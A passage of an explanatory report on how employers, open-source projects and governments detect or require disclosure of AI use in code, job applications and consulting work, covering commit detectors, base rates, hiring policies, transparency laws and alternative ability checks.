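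Four projects explicitly don't require disclosure. The database project ClickHouse calls AI a normal tool, like a keyboard. Where contributors act on that view, a commit without a trailer doesn't suggest that its author worked without AI. Hora and Robbes didn't check whether contributors follow any of these rules.

### Searching for unsigned AI work

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over a pull request to an open-source media player. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it because it looked AI-generated, although its commits carried no sign of an AI agent. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted some code. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the commits don't show who was right.

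Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could detect AI agents' commits without attribution marks. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, including about 170,000 from June 2025 to August 2026 that were identifiable as the work of five AI agents. They removed the trailers and other identifying marks, trained detectors on some of the projects, and tested them on the rest.

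A detector's AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1. The best detector reached 0.859, so it ranked about six pairs in seven correctly.

An employer or maintainer has to decide which commits to flag in a long list, not in pairs like these. Agents had made 5.9% of the 2.7 million test commits, or about 160,000. With the threshold the researchers chose, the detector flagged about 240,000 commits. Only about 80,000 of these were agent commits, a precision of 0.332. The other 160,000 flagged commits were labeled "human" in the test data. The detector missed the remaining 80,000 agent commits.

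Some of those 160,000 alarms may have been correct. A commit counted as "human" if it carried no recognized sign of AI and didn't come from a known bot, so this group would include programmers who turned off Claude Code's trailer or pasted in code from a chatbot. The true precision could therefore be higher than a third, but nobody knows by how much. The test also used commits whose agents had signed them, and people who hide their AI use may edit the AI's code more.

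### Why good detectors flag so many people

Taking the labels as correct, the detector flagged about half of the agent commits and only 6.3% of the human ones. Most flagged commits were human because there were 16 human commits for every agent one. The share of agent commits is called the base rate, and it makes an enormous difference to what a flag means. If the detector kept the same rates of hits and false alarms, 1,000 commits would produce these results:

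| Agent commits in 1,000 | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Chance that a flagged commit is an agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 62 | 7% |
| 59 | 29 | 59 | 33% |
| 200 | 99 | 50 | 66% |
| 500 | 249 | 31 | 89% |

Horikawa and colleagues observed this effect when they trained another detector on commits from June 2025 and tested it, unchanged, on commits from the following months. Over that period, Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, and the precision of the detector's flags for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320. Precision rose because there were more agent commits to find. The detector hadn't become clearly better at ranking commits, and it still missed more than nine in ten of the agent commits.

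False alarms almost certainly don't fall evenly on everyone, so checking an applicant's whole history instead of one commit is less reliable than the average rates suggest. At those rates, someone with 200 commits written alone would have about 13 flagged, and someone whose 200 commits were all by agents would have about 99, a difference an employer could easily see.

The detectors rely mainly on commit messages. In a typical project, the median message is 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for humans. A detector that used only the messages had an AUC of 0.859, the same as one that also used the code. With the code alone, the AUC fell to 0.716. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size from the same project and month, the best detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600.

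A detector that treats long messages as a sign of AI use could repeatedly flag a programmer who explains every change carefully and miss one who tells an agent to write short messages. An employer who relied on it might reject people for documenting their work well. The problem may get worse, because human-written messages have also become longer since AI tools appeared.

Asking a current chatbot to identify agents' commits doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given 16 labeled examples, reached an AUC of 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits. With agents making 5.9% of commits, only about one in seven of the commits it flagged would be an agent's. Commits from new tools are even harder to detect. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the best overall detector identified Claude Code's commits barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.524.

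### AgenTag's balanced test

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), published two months earlier, seems much more encouraging. It separated AI-written from human-written pull requests with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 is high only when both precision and the share of AI work detected are high.

The main difference from the study of commits is that Ghaleb tested equal numbers of AI and human pull requests. Pull requests are also easier to classify than commits because they come with a title and a description, and often contain several commits. Suppose AgenTag classifies 89% of each kind correctly, which would give its F1 score of 0.89. If agents had written only 5.9% of the pull requests, about a third of those it flagged would be AI-written, almost the same as in the study of commits. In a stricter test, which used text alone and projects the detector hadn't seen, F1 was 0.81. By the same calculation, about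 a fifth of the flagged pull requests would be AI-written.

Ghaleb also provides the best evidence that "human" labels are unreliable. Of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset labels as human, 334 (5%) contain an explicit sign of AI, such as a trailer naming a tool. Ghaleb removed these signs from AgenTag's input, but 39% of the "human" pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's had originally contained one. Some of the detector's apparent mistakes were therefore errors in the labels. The other 61% could be undisclosed AI work or the work of people who write like an AI, and the detector can't distinguish the two.

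Hiding all explicit signs of which agent wrote a pull request barely affected AgenTag's ability to identify Copilot, which has habits such as opening with a commit called "Initial plan", but it lowered the F1 score for Claude Code from 0.72 to 0.45. Claude Code discloses its work by default, but once a user turns that off, it is the hardest of the five agents to recognize. Ghaleb adds that users could make detection even harder by instructing an agent to write in a plain, human style.

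Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help maintainers choose which commits to look at first, but can't replace a record made at the time. They suggest that projects require a trailer and check for it automatically, and that toolmakers store attribution in signed data that survives editing and squashing. A signature would show that the record came from the tool and hadn't been altered since, but not that the record was accurate. VS Code, for example, could have signed its false Copilot credits.

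## What employers and clients require, and how they check it

Employers who can't rely on trailers or detectors can still set rules about AI use and test people's ability directly. Several employers publish their rules for applicants, and governments have written rules for the consultants they hire. Many of these rules cover what people may use AI for, but fewer require them to disclose that use.

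### Rules for job applicants

The AI company Anthropic used to ban AI assistants from applications, saying in its job postings that it wanted to evaluate applicants' "non-AI-assisted communication skills", as Fortune (2025) reported. By July 2025 it had dropped the ban. Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, applicants should write the first draft of their résumé and answers themselves, and may then use its model Claude to refine them. They do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise. Anthropic asks applicants to be transparent but doesn't ask them to state what Claude changed, and it names no penalty. Recruiters would struggle to enforce the first-draft rule because the finished answer may not show whether the applicant or Claude drafted it.

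Civil Service Careers' *A candidate's guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* lets applicants to Britain's Civil Service use AI to structure and polish accounts of their own experience, but not to invent experience or answer interview questions. Applicants must confirm that their information is true, and recruiters may reject applications that use AI inappropriately. The confirmation doesn't cover who wrote the text, so someone who led a project could have AI write the whole account from a few notes and still truthfully confirm the information.

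The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Using artificial intelligence (AI)* lets people applying to become judges in England and Wales use AI to improve the grammar, clarity and structure of examples they have written, but not to create any. The commission treats a breach as a matter of integrity. It may disqualify the applicant from the current competition and future ones, and report them to their professional regulator.

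In the earlier example, an applicant who risked only rejection did better by hiding AI use whenever the chance of discovery was below 50%. If discovery also brings a loss equal to 90% of what the job is worth to the applicant, hiding is the better choice only when that chance is below 5%. Few employers can threaten a loss that large, because most applicants don't have a professional license to lose.

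Two software companies ask for disclosure. One of them, Datadog, warns that it may disqualify applicants who don't disclose their use of AI tools. But it allows AI help with résumés and cover letters, and its policy doesn't specify whether applicants must mention that help, or where. How cautious applicants are might therefore determine whether they disclose nothing or everything down to a corrected comma.

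Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, asks candidates to say if they used AI and promises not to penalize them. Sonar probably means it, though people in the Macquarie experiment also believed that a disclosure wouldn't affect their judgment. Sonar also wants people who have made AI part of their work and asks about this in every interview, so a candidate who did a take-home exercise without AI has a reason to claim that AI helped.

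The design company Canva has candidates use AI in front of an interviewer, so it doesn't need to ask whether they used it. Newton's *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* explains that the company now expects this in technical interviews for several engineering roles. By contrast, where Amazon's rule against unauthorized AI tools applies, candidates must acknowledge that they won't use them in an interview or assessment, and recruiters can disqualify those they catch, according to GeekWire.

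| Employer | Written application | Tests and interviews | Disclosure of AI use | Penalty named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI may refine the applicant's draft | No AI unless told otherwise | No separate statement | None |
| UK Civil Service | AI may polish true accounts | No AI | None, but applicants confirm their information is true | Possible rejection |
| Judicial Appointments Commission | AI may improve the applicant's own examples | No AI | None | Disqualification, also from future competitions; report to regulator |
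| Datadog | AI allowed if the result is accurate | AI allowed in designated coding interviews and as an aid in take-home work | Required | Possible disqualification |
| Sonar | No separate rule | AI welcome for coding, except in one simple test | Requested | None |
| Canva | No separate rule | AI expected in coding interviews for some roles | Unnecessary, because the interviewer is watching | None |

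Applicants can use a lot of AI without mentioning it and still follow the first three employers' rules, so these employers learn nothing when an applicant doesn't disclose AI use. The rules have some value because they protect the truth of what applicants claim about themselves, but they leave the writing as weak a guide to ability as before.

### What the law requires

No law in force seems to impose a general duty on workers to tell an employer or client that they used AI. The two best-known transparency laws apply to people other than workers, or protect people other than employers and clients.

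Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output detectable by software as AI-generated. It also requires people and organizations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Under this rule, a freelance designer who makes a deepfake for an advertisement might have to tell the audience, but not the client. The rule doesn't cover cover letters, because nobody publishes them to inform the public.

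California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio those systems make. The companies must also offer a free tool that detects the marks. An employer could use such a tool to check a designer's portfolio, though people can sometimes remove the marks. The Act doesn't require marks in text, so it doesn't help anyone check a written application or a report.

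Most workers have a duty to disclose AI use only if their employer or client creates one. Some professions have stricter rules. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance, lawyers must answer truthfully when a client asks whether they used generative AI. Under ordinary law, an employee who lies when asked directly about AI use may lose the job, and a contractor who breaks a "no AI" clause may have to return the fee.

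### Deloitte's refund

In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm refunded the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations over A$97,000 for a review of the computer system the department uses to automate penalties for people on welfare. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce the report and replaced the July version with a corrected one in September, according to the news coverage and correction note quoted by Willison (2025). The department said the substance of the review hadn't changed.

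A declaration of AI use might have led the department to check the references sooner, but it couldn't have shown which ones were false, which anyone could find out by looking them up. The refund worked somewhat like the warranties that Grossman proposed for claims nobody can check, since it depended on faults in the report and not on how much of it AI had written. But it was less than a quarter of the price, and a future client can learn little from it about which of Deloitte's consultants would have caught the errors.

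### What contractors declare to governments

Deloitte signed the contract in December 2024. Three months later, the Australian government published model clauses for suppliers who use AI in their services. AGS's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) describes these clauses, which require a consultant to get the buyer's approval before using AI, check the accuracy of the AI's output and keep detailed records of its use. The buyer can also ban particular systems.

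Australia's Department of Finance has put similar terms into the standard documents for two panels of approved suppliers, one of them for management consultants. An agency that asks for a quote now chooses whether to allow AI. If it does, the consultant must state which systems they plan to use, how and to what extent, and how they will handle the data. A government plan, summarized by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, also holds consultants responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

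Lawyers at Mallesons warn agencies to think about how the approval clause will work before copying it, because it is broad. Read literally, it might require written approval for an AI tool that takes notes in a meeting. If so, a buyer could receive a long list of trivial uses and overlook the one that matters.

The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025) contains sample questions that departments can put to companies bidding for contracts. These include whether the bidder used AI to help write the bid, whether someone checked the result for accuracy, and whether the service itself will involve AI. Departments must not score the answers, which should make bidders less afraid to answer truthfully, but it also means the answers can't directly help a department choose between bidders. For that, the guidance suggests further checks where AI use creates a risk, such as site visits, clarification questions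 and presentations.

In June 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause on language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the draft, which would give contractors 120 days from starting work to tell the contracting officer which language models they used, unless the contract set another date. They would also have to name the companies that develop and run those models. The draft exempted AI built into common products such as word processors, although a word processor's assistant can now draft a whole report. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the agency issued a revised clause, which took effect on October 19 and included some changes that industry groups had requested.

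| Rule | What the contractor declares | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian consulting panels | Which AI systems, how and to what extent, and how they handle data | The agency buying the service | When quoting |
| UK sample questions | Whether AI helped write the bid or will be part of the service | The department inviting bids | With the bid |
| US draft clause of June 2026 | Which language models, and who develops and runs them | The contracting officer | Within 120 days of starting work, by default |

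The American draft is mainly about protecting government data, and a list of models is useful for that. Australia's "to what extent" question is closer to attribution, but the consultant answers it before doing the work and on behalf of a firm. A client who wants to know whether a particular analyst can spot a bad assumption would have to find out another way.

### Checks that don't depend on a declaration

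Employers can also test ability without asking anyone to admit to using AI. The available checks measure different things:

| Check | What it measures | Main cost | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test without AI | Ability without AI | A room or a supervisor, and often travel | Hidden tools; memorized exercises |
| Test with AI allowed | Ability with AI | Hard new tasks and skilled interviewers | Letting AI do everything; showing off prompts |
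| Questions about submitted work | Understanding of that work | An expert's time for each applicant | Rehearsed answers; an earpiece |
| Paid trial | Ability under the job's real conditions | Wages, supervision and the applicant's free time | Outside help; unusual effort |
| Saved drafts or session logs | How the person worked | Reading time and loss of privacy | Retyping AI text; using a second AI |

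### Tests without AI

An employer learns little from a test meant to be taken without AI unless someone supervises it. Cheap online tests are becoming more popular as employers give up on cover letters. In LeadDev's *Cover letters used to mean something* (2025), Vikas Aditya, the head of the testing company HackerEarth, says that "cover letters are dead and skills assessments are in". Software grades HackerEarth's screening test, which has multiple-choice questions and a short coding task. When Canva gave AI tools its old interview questions on programming fundamentals, the tools answered correctly within seconds. An applicant alone at home can presumably use AI to do the same with a short coding task, so the test could fail in the same way as the cover letter it replaced.

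A video call isn't much safer. Newton describes tools made to help candidates cheat in interviews without detection. GeekWire reports that some companies have gone back to interviewing on site. This works better but costs more, and much of the burden falls on applicants who live far away or care for children.

In a 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that job performance had a correlation of about 0.33 with scores on tests that imitate the job and 0.42 with scores from structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions. Those jobs mostly didn't involve generative AI. If the new job does, a test taken without AI measures a slightly different ability from the one the employer needs. At the highest correlation that Riedl and Weidmann found between people's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI, even a perfect test of one would explain only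 about 41% of the variation in the other.

When a job requires ability without AI, a supervised test is still the most direct way to measure it. At Sonar, engineering candidates may code with AI during most of the hiring process, but they also solve one very simple problem without it. This short test identifies candidates who can't program at all, though not those who are excellent.

### Tests with AI

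Meta said in an internal post that it was developing coding interviews with an AI assistant because they are closer to the real job and make cheating with AI "less effective". CIOTechOutlook's *Meta Lets Candidates Use AI in Interviews, Reflects SV Trend* quotes the post.

The danger is that the AI does the whole task, so Canva replaced short textbook exercises with larger, vaguer ones, such as building a control system for takeoffs and landings at a busy airport. The formula from Peh and colleagues shows why this helps. In the earlier example, the AI's own answer passed 80% of the time, and only about a ninth of the information about the candidate remained. If a harder task cuts that rate to 20%, two thirds remains.

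The employer has to keep making the task harder, though. Newton wrote in June 2025 that a single prompt couldn't solve Canva's new problems, but expected that the format might need changes within six months. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then. Interviewers can partly avoid this problem by judging how candidates work instead of whether the program runs. Hörnlund (2025), in *AI Interview Success*, marks down Canva candidates who hand everything to the AI and those who show off clever prompts and lose sight of the task. When an interviewer asks a question, candidates should say what they think before consulting the AI.

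Newton reports that these interviews provide "strong predictive signals" about candidates' performance, but gives no figures. Newton also found that candidates with little experience of AI often struggled, and attributes this to poor judgment about when to trust it. Some may have struggled only because the program was unfamiliar, which a few weeks in the job would fix. Canva tells candidates about the format beforehand so that they can practice, which should reduce this problem. Candidates there also bring their own tools, so one with an expensive subscription may have an advantage. Google avoids that in its pilot by having candidates use its Gemini model, according to Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026).

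### Questions about submitted work

An interviewer can quickly find out that someone doesn't understand their own work. In *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, Jenney (2026) describes interviewing for an AI startup that let candidates use any AI tool. One candidate had a correct solution but couldn't explain its first line. About 20% of the candidates couldn't explain how their solutions worked, which an employer who looked only at the code would have missed.

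That is one interviewer's recollection of one company, and it doesn't show whether the candidates who could explain their code later did better work. It does suggest that the question reveals differences between candidates that the finished work doesn't. The question is also fair to people who used AI well, since they can answer it without apologizing. Datadog and Sonar both tell candidates to expect such questions about take-home work.

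Written questions are a much weaker check. LeadDev quotes Paul DeMott, a technology executive who recommends asking applicants how they redesigned a recent database to save more than 200 milliseconds per query, because he believes only someone who had done it could answer. But an AI system can write a convincing answer in a few seconds. The question works better in conversation, where the interviewer can ask what went wrong the first time and follow up on the answer.

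Candidates can rehearse explanations with an AI, and Sonar mentions earpieces that feed people answers. New questions and tasks are harder to prepare for. Sonar may have candidates debug their code during the interview, and a client could ask a consultant how a market study's advice would change if prices fell by a tenth. An employer who needs to know what someone can do without AI still has to test that separately. People who are nervous or speaking a second language may explain their work badly even though they understand it well.

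### Trials and references

A paid trial comes closest to the job. If the trial allows the same tools as the job, the employer doesn't have to decide how to weigh ability with AI against ability without it. But a week's trial for three finalists at $1,000 each costs $3,000, not counting supervision, and people who already have a job may be unable to take a week off. Applicants may also work harder than they would once hired, and in a remote trial someone else could help them. Trials resemble the job-like tests that psychologists have studied, but there seems to be no research on how well they predict performance now that applicants have AI.

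For small freelance jobs, a separate trial makes no sense, because a client can just hire someone for one small task and judge the work. That favors freelancers who can afford to start with small tasks.

Employers can use a reference to learn how a candidate performed in an earlier job. In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler describes an experiment he ran with Sara Heller in which randomly chosen young people got a short recommendation letter from their summer job supervisor. Having access to a letter raised their employment over the next year by 4.5% and their earnings over four years by 4.9%. Kessler argues that it doesn't matter if the supervisor wrote the letter with AI, because its value comes from the supervisor's willingness to stand by it. Although the letters helped the workers, the results don't show that employers hired better people because of them.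 Someone looking for a first job also has no supervisor to ask for a letter.

### Drafts and session logs

A log can show things that a finished report leaves out, such as the consultant's correction of a wrong assumption, so it can be good evidence of ability with AI. But nobody seems to have tested whether employers who read logs choose better workers. The freelancers in Almog's study also did slightly worse work when they knew an evaluator would see how often they relied on AI.

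Saved drafts are easier to read than full logs but easier to fake. A document's history can show that someone typed a report over three evenings, but not whether they copied it from another screen. LeadDev quotes DeMott's advice that programmers link to their public code as "unfakeable evidence" of skill. That advice is out of date because people can easily remove AI trailers.

Logs may also expose more than the applicant's skill, such as a previous client's figures, half-formed ideas or a question about an illness that the applicant typed while working. The Civil Service tells applicants not to give AI tools sensitive information about their organization, and a log could reveal that someone had done so. An applicant who shares a log to prove their honesty to a new client may break a duty to a former client. Applicants who remove the private parts could also remove the unflattering ones.

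Australia's model clauses require consultants to keep records of AI use, which the buyer might need only if something goes wrong. This limits the loss of privacy but doesn't help with hiring. A better compromise for hiring may be to let applicants choose one piece of work, open its history on their own screen and explain two or three decisions to the interviewer. The employer can ask questions but doesn't keep a copy. Applicants will pick their best example, so employers would be wise to treat it as the upper end of what they usually do.

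### Who bears the cost

Coding jobs on Freelancer.com drew an average of 63 applicants after ChatGPT's release. Questioning each one for half an hour would take more than 30 hours. An employer who questions only five needs two and a half hours, but will often choose those five from written applications, which no longer reveal much. Able applicants who don't stand out in writing are then never questioned, though questioning is the better check.

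Testing everyone at the start would solve that problem by moving the work to the applicants. If 63 people each take a supervised one-hour test for a single job, 62 of them spend that hour without getting the job. Someone who applies for 40 such jobs spends a working week on tests. The burden might discourage people who aren't serious, as writing a careful letter once did, but it also discourages people with little free time, who are no less able. Employers who need the same skill could reduce the total time by accepting each other's results, so that each applicant takes one supervised test and sends the score to all of them.
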